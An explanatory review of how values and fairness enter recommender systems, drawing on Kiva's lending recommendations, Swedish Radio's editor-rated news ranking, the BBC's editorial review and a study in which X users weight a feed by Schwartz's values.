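Lenders have other preferences that employees found hard to accept, such as refusing to fund beauty salons because they seem unimportant. But if Kiva pushes lenders too hard toward neglected borrowers, some may leave, which would mean less money for everyone. Employees in both the 2023 and 2026 studies worried about "playing God".

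### What an exposure measure counts

*Provider fairness* is fairness toward the people whose items a system recommends. Researchers often measure it by exposure, which is how often a group's items are recommended. Before Kiva had a recommender, *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) applied such a measure to eight months of the site's lending records, treating regions as the providers. In simulated recommendations, loans from Oceania appeared a tenth as often as expected from their share of the available loans.

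One way to express this is as a ratio:

exposure ratio = group's share of recommendations / group's share of available loans

A ratio of 1 means that a group appears in recommendations in proportion to its number of loans. As an invented example, suppose a site has 1,000 loans from three regions and makes 10,000 recommendations.

| Region | Loans | Recommendations | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
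| North | 500 | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| Center | 300 | 3,600 | 1.2 |
| South | 200 | 400 | 0.2 |

The South has 20 percent of the loans but gets 4 percent of the recommendations, so its ratio is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. To raise the ratio to 1, the site would have to recommend southern loans 2,000 times instead of 400.

Suppose the site does this and shows every southern loan ten times. Half of the southern borrowers smile in their photos. Lenders contribute after 20 percent of the recommendations with a smiling photo and 5 percent of the others. The smiling borrowers then get an average of 2 contributions each, and the others get an average of 0.5, although both groups have an exposure ratio of 1.

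Kiva's employees raised this concern. One expected lenders to prefer a large, clear picture of a smiling face, and another pointed out that people in some cultures are less likely to smile for a photo. The ratio also ignores position. Kiva's rows hold between 11 and 20 loans but show only four until the lender pages to the right, so lenders are much less likely to see a loan in fifteenth place than one in first.

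### Letting fairness concerns compete

*Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that can pursue several kinds of fairness at once. It draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many preferences into one decision and includes voting methods such as the Borda rule. The voters in this system are fairness concerns, each represented by a small program called a fairness agent, rather than models of people as in Pittsburgh.

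Each agent makes three calculations:

- It rates how fair recent recommendations have been by its own standard, from 0 (completely unfair) to 1 (completely fair).
- It rates how suitable the current lender is for its concern, also from 0 to 1. In the researchers' example, an agent for regions gives a higher rating to someone who has lent in many regions.
- It scores the available loans by how much each would help its concern.

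When a lender arrives, an ordinary recommender scores loans by the lender's likely interest. In the *allocation* phase, the system gives influence to agents whose concerns have recently been poorly served and that have a high suitability rating for this lender. In the *choice* phase, it combines those agents' scores with the recommender's to produce the final list.

Aird and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which three of six loans are recommended to a lender. A lottery picks one agent, whose scores get a weight of 0.25, while the recommender's get 0.75. The lender has supported many kinds of business, but only in Central America and the Middle East, so the agent for health loans has a better chance in the lottery than the agent for African loans. In the example, the agent for health loans wins.

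| Loan | Recommender's score | Health agent's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Central America | 0.3 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Clothing, Middle East | 0.6 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Clothing, Central America (large loan) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Health, Africa | 0.0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Clothing, Middle East (another borrower) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Agriculture, Africa | 0.0 | 0 | 0.000 |

The Central American health loan rises to the top with a score of 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. The African health loan gets the same boost but misses the list because the recommender predicts no interest in it. The African loan would displace the large clothing loan only if the agent's weight were above one-third.

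Since the list contains no African loans, the Africa agent's rating of recent fairness falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The agent is now likely to win the next lottery, and the next lender, who has similar tastes, sees an African loan in third place. When a third lender arrives, all four agents in the example are satisfied, so the lender sees the recommender's list unchanged.

The design has the advantage of intervening only when some concern needs attention, and it tries to choose lenders who won't mind. But choosing lenders this way means that someone who has only ever funded one region will seldom see loans from anywhere else. The system also compares the agents' ratings directly, so 0.5 from the health agent has to mean the same degree of unfairness as 0.5 from the Africa agent, which Aird and colleagues admit is a somewhat strong assumption.

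The researchers also list seven possible concerns that had at least some support in the interviews. One calls for more exposure for countries whose loans attract less funding, and another for exposure in proportion to each loan's chance of repayment. If loans to neglected countries are also riskier, one agent will act to give those loans more exposure and the other to give them less. The system can balance the two, but someone has to decide which concerns get an agent and how much weight the agents have against the lender's interests. The researchers tested the system on real and synthetic datasets and said that their examples did not commit Kiva to any design.

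### Three kinds of justice

Ekstrand and colleagues observe that interviews like those at Kiva help identify general ideas of fairness, but that putting these ideas into a system takes further steps. The 2026 study took some of these steps by asking employees which measures would help them monitor the recommender.

Nine employees from five departments took part between December 2024 and June 2025. They had worked at or with Kiva for an average of five and a half years. The researchers held three workshops on Zoom, each with two to four participants and two one-hour sessions. They mixed departments as far as schedules allowed.

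In the first session, participants told stories about times they had worried about fairness at work. They then designed search results for a new lender, who has no history on Kiva. In the second session, they designed a personalized email for an existing lender. For each task, they listed every factor that mattered for fairness to borrowers or lenders and picked the three most important. They discussed how to weigh these and how each would affect stakeholders, then described what the page or email would look like. They ended each session by discussing how Kiva would know whether it had succeeded.

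One participant suggested rotating loans the way a farmers' market rotates its vendors, so that each gets a good stall at some point. Another wanted lenders to choose, when they arrive, between finding a loan themselves and letting Kiva suggest one.

All three groups agreed on three indicators. The most popular were the funding rates of loans about to expire or nearly funded, and lender conversion, meaning how many lenders become regular users. Participants argued that more regular lenders would mean more money for borrowers, which is true overall. But conversion is an odd measure of fairness, because it could rise while a neglected region got nothing, and Kiva would have reason to track it even if it didn't care about fairness.

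Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues organized the results using organizational justice theory, which grew out of research on how employers treat employees. The theory distinguishes three kinds of justice, and the table gives one of the study's indicators for each.

| Kind of justice | What it means | Indicator for Kiva |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | The outcomes are fair | Funding rates by region |
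| Procedural | The process is consistent and transparent, and people have some control over it | Share of lenders who search for themselves instead of relying on recommendations |
| Interactional | The organization treats and portrays people respectfully and informs them clearly | Emotion conveyed in borrowers' photos |

The problem with smiling photos belongs under interactional justice. Kiva could compare funding across kinds of photos to detect an effect that an exposure ratio misses.

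Some of the indicators are not ready to use. Kiva can calculate funding rates from its records, but the study also proposes tracking the "quality of information" without a method for measuring it. The procedural indicator is hard to interpret. Many lenders might search for themselves because they enjoy choosing or because the recommendations are bad.

The researchers accept some ambiguity in the indicators because they want them to start discussions. They call them *boundary objects*, meaning things that different groups can use together while understanding them differently. For example, an employee who works with borrowers might look at the figures on photos and explain how hard it is to take a good one, while an employee who works with lenders might look at the same figures and explain which photos raise money. This seems a sensible use for the indicators, since no participant could predict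 how improving one would affect the others. It also leaves the hardest decisions to whoever has authority at Kiva after the discussion.

### Measures from the people being ranked

For *Recommend Me?* (2024), Smith, Satwani and colleagues held four focus groups with 13 providers. Six post art, videos and other content online, and seven use dating apps, where the recommended items are people's own profiles. Participants described unfair experiences and wrote down their own goals and definitions of fairness. Each then designed a measure, including the data it would need and the result that would count as fair.

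The content creators mostly wanted more exposure. One proposed that average exposure should be within 5 percent across demographic groups, which could mean within 5 percentage points or within a relative difference of 5 percent. If it means percentage points, the platform could pass the test even if one group's posts reached 6 percent of potential viewers on average and another's reached 2 percent, which is three times as much exposure for the first group.

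Dating app users more often complained of exposure to the wrong people. Some had excluded men in their settings but still got likes from them, and one received racist messages from someone outside their stated preferences. So one participant wanted to count how many categorically incompatible profiles the app shows each user. An ordinary exposure ratio would count this unwanted exposure as a benefit.

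Providers also disagreed with each other. An illustrator thought Instagram should ban AI-generated art, but another participant in the same group made such art and would have found a ban unfair. Several people doubted that measures would help at all. One feared that developers would stop caring about people's experiences once the number looked good. Another observed that a platform could meet its target by becoming so hostile to a small group that its members left.

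These are good reasons to keep asking providers about their experiences after a measure is in place. The focus groups were small and their members mostly white and female, so they are better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common those problems are. Many participants also knew little about how the algorithms worked, so it was hard for them to tell whether an algorithm had caused a bad experience.

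*De-centering the (Traditional) User*, whose lead author, Robin Burke, also worked on the Kiva studies, argues more generally for starting with what people value. Researchers have usually evaluated recommenders by how much they benefit the people who receive recommendations. Burke and the other authors want evaluators to identify each stakeholder's values, derive goals from them, and only then choose measures. On a music service, for example, a songwriter who wants recognition might care about being included in playlists, while a listener who wants personal development might care about learning more about music. Play counts would not capture either goal very well.

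Their framework also includes "upstream" stakeholders, who contribute no items but are affected by the recommender through the providers. At Kiva, these would include a lending partner's future clients, who don't appear on the site but depend on the partner getting its money back. An exposure ratio for current loans doesn't account for these clients.

An evaluator can also measure effects on a group without making the algorithm optimize for those effects. This could reduce the risk that the measure becomes a target, though managers may still try to improve the number. The music example is hypothetical, and the authors warn that typical recommender datasets contain little or no information about anyone except the users.

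### Employees speaking for borrowers

The Kiva research can be criticized for relying on employees to speak for everyone else. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) notes that the interview study examined how Kiva prioritizes lenders, borrowers and lending partners without involving them directly. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that employees could offer only anecdotes and opinions about how fairness affects these groups. They held pilot interviews with one lender and one employee of a lending partner, but left these out of the analysis because the pilots were preparation for a separate study.

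Researchers have paid a little more attention to the lenders' side. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, asked people which explanations would help them if Kiva introduced fairness-aware recommendations. Smith and colleagues later reported that participants liked a short pop-up explanation, which let them decide whether to act on a fairness concern instead of feeling manipulated.

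Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues give several reasons for holding their workshops with employees. Employees will decide what Kiva does about fairness, so they need to find the indicators useful. They also understand the trade-offs, and different departments work closely with different stakeholders. The researchers had no access to lenders' details, for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers around the world would have raised logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties.

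The first reason is convincing for the use of the indicators, since a dashboard that employees don't understand would help nobody. But that doesn't mean employees know what the dashboard should contain. They can see which loans fail to attract funding, but they may not know whether a borrower found the photo humiliating or felt pressure to tell a sad story. Neither study asked borrowers whether they want more strangers to see their faces and financial troubles, and the dating app users' answers suggest the question is important.

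Employees also have an interest in keeping lenders happy, which may help explain why conversion was so popular. Kiva's head of data science, Pradeep Ragothaman, co-wrote both studies and helped choose the first people to interview in 2023. His involvement gave the researchers unusual access but may have made some employees less willing to criticize.

It is hard in practice to involve borrowers, but less so to involve lending partners, which are organizations in regular contact with Kiva. The researchers suggest working through local partners or community groups in future, or letting people contribute indicators online in their own time. They warn that this could give too much influence to whoever is most vocal or available. Partners also have their own interests, and one employee mentioned that some charge high interest rates that can hurt vulnerable borrowers. So far, borrowers have not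 even been consulted, which is the lowest of the four levels of participation.

### What Kiva has put into use

The researchers have shared their findings with Kiva and plan to build a dashboard of justice indicators for its staff. They had not built it as of the 2026 study, and none of the studies reports that the social choice system runs on Kiva's site.

Kiva added a row called "Spotlighted by Kiva", which Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation*. Kiva got the idea from its own data, in which most loans reached their full amount within four days, but those that didn't tended to attract little interest until they were about to expire. It intended the row to help loans in this slow period, and its internal estimates suggested that promoting them could lead to about 2,000 more funded loans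 a year.

To fill the row, Kiva trained models to make thirty sets of predictions, one for each day that a loan can spend on the site, estimating the chance that a loan will fall short of its full amount that day. The system draws 100 loans at random, with better odds for loans that are more likely to fall short, and shows the 20 most likely to do so.

For 20 days in 2021, Kiva tested the row by showing it in second place to some visitors, while others saw a row of loans to groups there. Logged-in users added loans to their baskets 38 percent more often from the new row than from the one it replaced. For anonymous visitors, who rarely add anything, the increase was 126 percent. The other rows showed no statistically significant changes, and Kiva made the new row a permanent option for its layout algorithm.

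Burke and colleagues conclude that fairness need not worsen users' experience. The test supports this for an optional row that lenders can easily ignore, but the conclusion might not hold if Kiva changed the personal recommendations. The test is weaker evidence that the row made lending fairer. Neglected loans got more exposure because Kiva displayed them prominently, and a lender who adds a loan to a basket has not yet funded it. The published results don't show whether these loans reached their full amounts any sooner, which was the aim.

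The new row replaced one for another group that might also have a claim to the space. According to Aird and colleagues, Kiva's research found that loans over $5,000 are often very productive because they go to cooperatives, but that lenders are less likely to support them because each contribution makes less difference. More exposure for such loans is one of the seven concerns they list. The test compared how often lenders used the two rows, but did not measure which row did more for fairness.

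## Swedish public radio: editors' judgments as ranking scores

Kiva's employees had to guess what borrowers would consider fair, whereas editors at Sveriges Radio (SR), Sweden's public radio broadcaster, make judgments on other people's behalf as part of their job. They rate every news clip before publication, and software uses the ratings to order the news in SR's app and on its websites, the way a commercial feed uses predicted likes and replies.

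SR can ignore clicks more easily than most publishers. According to State Media Monitor's profile *Sveriges Radio*, about 98 percent of its income in 2025 came from an earmarked public fee, and it may not carry advertising. The law requires SR to be impartial, accurate and independent of the state and of economic and political interests, but doesn't specify which of the day's stories it should put first.

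### Three ratings for every clip

SR publishes its digital news as clips of one to two minutes that make sense without a presenter's introduction. App listeners get a playlist of 10 to 15 clips and can skip any, according to Prix Bohemia Radio's *Top news* (2020). By 2024 SR was producing about 360 clips a day, according to its head of AI in the Reuters Institute's *How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype*.

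Olle Zachrison explained the rating system in 2020, when he was head of digital news development at Swedish Radio (SR). He wrote that SR had around 40 playlists and websites for news, including one for each of its 26 local stations. Editors spent many hours moving stories up and down these lists as the day went on. In September 2020, after a trial, the local newsrooms began to leave this job to an algorithm.

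The algorithm needs three ratings from the duty editor. The table combines Zachrison's description with the checklist questions in Hamburg Media School's interview *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*.

| Rating | Levels | What the editor considers |
|---|---|---|
| News value | Extraordinary, large, standard or light | Does the story affect a lot of people? Is SR the first to report it? |
| SR values | The degree to which the clip meets public service values | Does it cover a place or community that rarely gets coverage? Does it include unique voices of people affected? Is the reporter on location? Does it convey strong emotions? Does it tell its story compellingly in sound? Did it arise from dialogue with listeners? |
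| Life span | Short, standard or long | How soon will it be out of date? A traffic report gets a short life span and an investigation a long one. |

The questions about SR values don't cover accuracy or impartiality, presumably because every clip must have both, so neither can help rank one clip above another. Some of the listed qualities, such as strong emotions and compelling sound, would appeal just as much to a commercial producer. An investigation based on tax records might have none of the six qualities, although it could do more for the public than a vivid street interview. It would need a high news value and a long life span to rank high.

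### From rating to position

The system turns the three ratings into a score, which starts to fall as soon as SR publishes the clip. In Zachrison's example, a significant story with strong SR values and a standard life span might start with 25 points, which would put it at the top on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new story with a standard news value and average SR values would overtake it.

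Zachrison does not give the formula, so this example uses invented points. A large story gets 15 points and a standard one 10. Strong SR values add 10 points, average ones 6 and none 0. A clip loses 8 points an hour if its life span is short, 4 if it is standard and 2 if it is long. In the example, a reporter visits a village whose health center is about to close and interviews patients there.

| Clip | Ratings | 7:00 | 8:00 | 10:00 |
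|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health center to close | Large, strong SR values, standard life span | 25 | 21 | 13 |
| Crash blocks the highway | Standard, no SR values, short life span | – | 10 | 0 |
| Council passes its budget | Standard, average SR values, standard life span | – | – | 16 |

The health center story leads at 7:00 and 8:00, but at 10:00 the new budget story goes straight to the top. Once the health center story has been out for more than two and a quarter hours, any new clip that starts with 16 points will outrank it. If the reporter had stayed at the desk and earned only average SR values, the story would have started with 21 points and stayed ahead of such clips for an hour and a quarter, an hour less than with the trip to the village. With the trip and a long life span, it would have stayed ahead for four and a half hours, so a hurried editor's choice of life span can matter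 more than the reporter's trip.

An editor who disagrees with the order can change a clip's ratings after publication, for example if the story turns out to be bigger than it seemed. The local desk rates the clips because its journalists know the area and SR wanted to avoid a bias toward the big cities. The checklist and scoring are the same everywhere because, as Zachrison told the Hamburg Media School, 26 stations can't have completely different ideas of what makes a story important.

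In the first months, local desks rated most clips "standard". This makes the automatic order less useful, because clips with the same news value differ only in their SR values, life span and age. If editors also leave the life span at its default, the list mostly puts the newest clips first, with a bonus for SR values.

### Whether listeners preferred the highly rated clips

SR later analyzed 32,600 clips, about three months of its output. In The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?*, Zachrison said that clips with both a high news value and high SR values had 30 to 40 percent more listening. This is an encouraging sign that public service values don't drive people away.

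But the ratings also determine where a clip appears, and more people hear the clips that come first. If 80 of every 100 people who open a playlist hear the first clip and 60 hear the second, the first gets 33 percent more listeners even if the two are equally good. SR found a difference of about that size, and the published figure doesn't separate the effect of a clip's position from that of its content.

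The figure also combines ratings for news value and SR values. Important news attracts listeners however a reporter tells it, so the figure can't show how much the SR values contributed. SR could measure their effect by comparing clips with the same news value and position, or by randomly swapping neighboring clips for some listeners.

### How a duty became a number, and the number changed the work

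Outside researchers followed the system from 2018 to 2023, observing work at SR and interviewing staff. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography based on this fieldwork, examines how SR handled its public service obligation to be distinctive, meaning different from what other media offer.

SR could not sort clips by distinctiveness directly, so it defined categories that an editor could apply to a single clip and record as data. According to the ethnography, the categories favored news that sounded authentic, with audio that conveyed a particular place and the reporter's presence in it. Once this sound counted toward the score, reporters worked to produce it, spending less time at their desks and using sound more creatively. SR's own evaluation, which Zachrison reported in 2020, also found that the system encouraged reporters to get out of the office.

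The ethnography argues that the system affected the organization mainly through this classification of good work, and much less through the automatic sorting. If so, SR might have gotten much of the benefit by giving editors the checklist and letting them order the clips by hand, though editors might have filled it in less carefully if their answers didn't determine the order. SR was also moving its news into short digital clips in the same years, which could have changed how reporters worked even without the ratings.

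More reporting from villages and streets is probably good for a broadcaster that wants to cover the whole country, although a clip can include the sounds of a place and still tell listeners little about it. In the dissertation *Spellistejournalistik* (2023), Torbjörn Rolandsson describes how SR's managers encouraged shorter clips that came to the point faster and had more appealing background sound, arguing that digital listeners were distracted. Rolandsson concludes that the boundary between public service and commercial news work often blurred, even though SR sorted its news by editors' classifications while most commercial media relied heavily on audience data.

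The ratings also gave managers a record of what every newsroom was doing. Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby (2022), in *Managing Public Service*, found that managers came to see this data as a kind of capital. The project was ostensibly about sorting news, but the data also helped managers learn how the organization worked, audit its activities and standardize how newsrooms judged stories, uses they had not planned at the start. By the time Zachrison listed the system's aims in 2020, one of them was to have the whole company rate stories in the same way.

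Journalists often complain that management by numbers overlooks their professional ideals. Carina Tenor, whose thesis on metrics in Swedish newsrooms is the subject of Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news*, compares them in this respect to nurses, teachers and social workers. SR's system avoids part of this problem because it measures the ideals themselves, but that also opens them to auditing. An editor whose manager looks at the desk's average for SR values has a reason to rate generously, which would make the ratings less useful for ordering the news. Rolandsson and colleagues show that auditing became one of the system's purposes. To check whether auditing inflated the ratings, SR could have a second desk rate some of the same clips.

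### The BBC: editors who judge the recommender

The BBC has a similar mission but a different kind of system. Its Royal Charter commits it to inform, educate and entertain everyone in the UK. Its recommenders suggest articles, programs and audio from a catalog that grows by thousands of items a day. The BBC makes or commissions all of it, so each item has already met its editorial standards. A recommender can still cause problems by what it combines, leaves out or shows to the wrong audience.

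By 2023 the BBC's data scientists had found no established set of measures that captured its public purposes, so they involved editors in judging the recommender's results. Editors first compile a list of difficult material, including political, legally risky and distressing items. The data scientists run a prototype on it, and the editors assess the recommendations with a rating scale and written comments. The data scientists then adjust the algorithm or add rules that block or demote certain content, and the editors review the results again. The recommender goes live only after its scores have reached a set threshold and stayed above a quality standard for several consecutive weeks.

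This is much less work for editors than rating every item, and it can catch a bad combination of two acceptable articles, which SR's ratings of single clips would miss. But the editors' approval is only a minimum standard. For recommenders that met it, the BBC still measured success by how often people clicked, a measure its own staff described as naive. Public service values could therefore keep a recommender off the site without having much influence on which item came first.

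BBC staff also made assumptions about what people wanted. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 11 people at the BBC and representatives of six other European public broadcasters for *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022). It found striking agreement among the teams working on recommendations that audiences wanted and expected personalization, but little public evidence that they did. The institute advised broadcasters to publish such evidence before adopting recommenders widely.

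### A language model that applies the checklist

A group of European public service newsrooms has automated the rating itself. YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* describes a system in which a large language model reads every article in a shared news hub and scores it from 0 to 5 on four values:

- **Cross-border relevance:** whether the story matters in other countries.
- **Forward looking:** whether it points to constructive answers as well as problems.
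- **Diversity:** whether it includes voices that people don't often hear.
- **In-depth analysis:** whether it explains why something matters.

Editors can look up the criteria behind a score and change the score, and their corrections are meant to improve the system. The newsrooms have been testing the system to preselect articles for a public page from the thousands that arrive each day, far more than editors could rate by hand.

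Two public service checklists can produce opposite rankings. The village health center story would score very high on SR's values, but a model using the European criteria should give it a 0 or 1 for cross-border relevance. Both results are reasonable because a local station and an international news page serve different people. "Public service" is therefore too vague to determine a ranking until someone decides which audience to serve.

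YEP News gives no figures for how often editors agree with the model or change its scores. If editors review only high-ranking articles, they will correct scores that are too high but miss good articles that the model has scored too low. Checking a random sample of low-scoring articles would reveal these mistakes.

### Asking the public for the scores

In all three systems, media professionals choose the values and decide what counts as meeting them. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO gives its audience a role by asking thousands of people a day, through a mobile app, about the public value of what they have watched. It uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, point out that NPO only gets ratings from people who have already chosen a program. They propose asking a representative sample of the whole country, in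 their case Australia.

Their "civic ground truth" consists of the public's own judgments of how important news is to society. The method has four steps:

1. Collect every article published in one month on News.com.au, a popular commercial site, recording only the headline, picture, author and date.
2. Have software describe each headline by features such as how prominent the people in it are (measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages), how emotional it is and how unusual its combinations of words are. Group similar articles and draw a sample from every group.
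3. Give each person in a nationally representative survey a random selection from the sample. Respondents read a short description of the public interest, then rate how far each article serves their personal interest and the public interest.
4. Train a model on the answers to predict the scores of other articles, and use these scores to rerank recommendations.

Selecting stories at random is the main improvement on NPO's poll, because people also rate news they would never have opened. Respondents can say that a story bores them but matters to society, which click data can't show.

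The fourth step looks like the weakest. The survey could cover only a small part of the news, and the rest would be scored from features of the headline. "Minister opens new bridge" and "Minister hid report on unsafe bridge" would score the same on Wikipedia visits if they were about the same minister. Emotional tone might separate them, but an exaggerated headline about something trivial could have the same tone as the second. A headline also can't show whether a reporter visited the scene, which SR's editors know because they have heard the clip.

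Meese and Herbertson write the description of the public interest and choose its components themselves, drawing on Australian law and earlier research, so they don't claim that their method is purely bottom-up. They expect some respondents to give answers that make them look like good citizens, but suggest this may help a survey that asks people to think as citizens. They want to develop several sets of scores for people with different civic priorities, so that the majority's views don't obscure those of minorities. In 2025 they had nearly finished the questionnaire and the collection of articles but had not run the survey, so the proposal had no results.

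The table compares who makes the judgments in the five systems.

| System | Who chose the values | Who makes the judgments | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR's news values | SR | Editors at the desk that made the clip | Every clip, before publication |
| BBC recommenders | The BBC, under its charter | Editors before launch, with users' clicks as the measure afterward | Samples of recommendations |
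| Public Service Algorithm | The participating newsrooms | A language model, with corrections by editors | Every article in the hub |
| NPO's poll | NPO | Viewers who use the polling app | Programs they have watched |
| Civic ground truth (proposed) | The researchers | A representative sample of the public | A sample of articles, which a model extends to the rest |

### Editors standing in for the public

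Relying on editors has two practical advantages. They have heard the whole clip, while listeners choose from a headline and a picture. They can also rate a clip before any listener has played it. A recommender that learns from behavior has no data on a new clip, and the news may be out of date by the time it has enough.

Editors at a public broadcaster also have a mandate that a random group of citizens lacks. SR must provide programs in Sweden's five national minority languages, including Sámi and Romani. News for such small groups might well score low on average in a national survey, and ranking by that score would fail people SR is legally required to serve. Ranking news by public opinion would also make a broadcaster less independent, because an organized campaign could influence it more easily.

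This mandate comes with some democratic control. A foundation owns SR, and the government appoints the foundation's board from nominees of the parties in parliament. A review board checks each year whether SR has done its job, and in June 2026 it decided that SR had done so in 2025, according to Mediemyndigheten's *Granskningsnämndens bedömning av public service-redovisningarna för 2025* (2026). But the annual review covers the whole company, so it is a very indirect check on whether a clip should rank higher because it "conveys strong emotions".

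Listeners have a small part in the system. They supply some of the story ideas and some of the voices in the stories, and clips get credit for both. They don't rate clips, and none of SR's accounts describes them as helping to write the checklist. SR regularly surveys the public, but the questions in its report for 2025 are mostly about the company and its output as a whole. In the latest figures, 71 percent of people had fairly or very high trust in SR's content and 6 percent had little. Attitudes were often less favorable among younger people, men, people with less education, people with a foreign background and supporters of right-wing parties. The ratings cannot show whether members of these groups would order the news differently from SR's editors.

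One survey question comes close to the purpose of the SR values. It asks weekly listeners whether they hear content about their own and other people's daily lives. SR wanted the share who agree to rise between 2020 and 2025, but it fell from 69 to 67 percent. This doesn't test the rating system, because the question covers all of SR's programs and SR revised one of its surveys in 2024. The result does suggest that listeners haven't noticed the kind of change SR saw in its newsrooms.

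The case for having editors rate individual clips is much stronger than the case for having them choose the criteria. Whether a reporter was on location is a fact that an editor can check in seconds. How much weight that should get relative to careful research done from the desk depends on what people want from public radio, and there is plenty of time to ask them. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends involving the public in the initial design and later evaluation of such systems, including people who don't use the service, since a public broadcaster has obligations to them too. SR could start by having a representative group of Swedes rate a few hundred clips on its existing scales. Where their ratings matched the editors', SR would have better grounds for letting editors judge on the public's behalf.

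### What engineers do with journalistic values

SR built its whole ranking on editorial values, which seems unusual. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organizations, including the BBC, the Dutch broadcaster NOS, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Seven of the nine personalized at least some of their news.

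In these organizations, journalistic values mostly enter the system as business rules, which filter or reorder what an algorithm has already selected. Twelve of the 15 interviewees described such rules as crucial, and one said the engineers and editors had developed them together. A rule might make weather stories expire quickly. Another keeps a service from recommending content under the heading "if you liked [political program]", because the organization doesn't want to promote a political persuasion.

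New rules often follow a mistake. One recommender attached a piece about Holocaust Memorial Day to a report on arson attacks at a synagogue in New York. An algorithm that compares texts would rate the two articles as closely related, but the editors thought the combination might be inappropriate.

Rules of this kind are good at preventing particular embarrassments but less suited to choosing which of a thousand unobjectionable articles to put first, so that choice tends to be based on whatever the algorithm predicts, usually clicks. The rules also accumulate. One interviewee described teams that had written different versions of essentially the same rule, none of them wrong. Another interviewee had built a dashboard that could show colleagues, with data, that "we are not doing what you asked".

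Limited time and money also restrict what engineers can do about values. Several of the interviewees' teams were small, and most named data and infrastructure as their main difficulty. *Balancing Needs and Values* (van Es and Nguyen, 2026) found a similar pattern among Dutch news organizations, which tended to prioritize technical work that served immediate business goals. The paper attributes this to practical constraints rather than to unwillingness to explore other values. SR's approach needs little machine learning, but an editor has to enter three ratings for each of 360 clips a day.

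Readers had even less influence on these systems than editors. One data scientist told Kareem and colleagues that every news site had tried giving readers full control over their news and then abandoned it, because such control makes it harder for a newsroom to push a story it considers important.

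## Letting users rank their feeds by their own values

On most social media feeds, the company sets the weights used to rank posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let X users set their own weights for each of 19 human values, then tested whether people could recognize their choices in the resulting feeds.

### Nineteen values in a circle

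The 19 values come from a 2012 refinement of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's original 1992 theory, which had ten. Schwartz looked for goals that people in all societies recognize and that guide them across many situations. His idea of a value is narrower than the one in value-sensitive design, which also includes everyday things such as morning tea.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
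| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

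The table uses the study's names for values, which replace some of Schwartz's terms with plainer ones. For example, "universal concern" became "equality", and "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming other people, became "respect".

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as caring and equality, reflect similar motivations, while opposite values, such as tradition and independent thought, tend to conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose the theory partly for this structure, because any ranking favors some values at the expense of others. But their ranking formula doesn't use the circle. The sliders are independent, so a user can set both tradition and independent thought to the maximum without any warning that they conflict.

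### From a post to a score

To find out which values a post expresses, the researchers sent its text, images and link descriptions to the language model GPT-4o, along with definitions of the 19 values and two example posts they had scored by hand. The model rated the post on every value from 0 to 6, where 1 means the post supports the value slightly and 6 means it supports it strongly. A 0 can mean that the post is unrelated to the value or that it contradicts it.

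The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), and the system calculates

score(i) = Σᵥ w(v) × r(i, v)

where r(i, v) is the model's rating of post i on value v, and w(v) is the user's weight. This is the same kind of weighted sum as an engagement score, but it uses ratings of what the post expresses instead of predictions of what the viewer will do. Posts with equal scores stay in the order X gave them.

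The researchers illustrate the formula with two imaginary users. Jeanne wants more self-transcendence and less self-enhancement, and Jeff wants the opposite. The table applies their weights for six values to two posts from the study. In one, an Amazon vice president explains a method for getting promoted, and the other announces a White House initiative on women's health research.

| Value | Promotion post | Health post | Jeanne's weight | Jeff's weight |
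|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Responsibility | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Equality | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Achievement | 6 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Power | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Wealth | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

For Jeanne, the health post scores 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 and the promotion post scores −6 − 3 = −9. For Jeff, the scores are −14 and 9, so he sees the two posts in the opposite order. If Jeanne decides she wants to hear about her colleagues' successes and raises her weight on achievement to 0.5, the promotion post's score rises to 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 0, the same as a post that expresses none of these values.

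Adding up the ratings favors posts that touch on many values. A post that scores 3 on caring, responsibility and equality gets 9 points from Jeanne, while a post that scores 6 on caring alone gets 6.

The double meaning of 0 also prevents Jeanne from using the caring slider to push down a cruel joke, which scores 0 on caring, the same as a photo of a sandwich. If the joke scores on pleasure, she could turn that slider down, but this would push harmless jokes down too.

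### Checking the labels

The researchers checked the model's ratings against 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 on average, while an individual rater's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model did worse than individual raters on only three of the 19 values.

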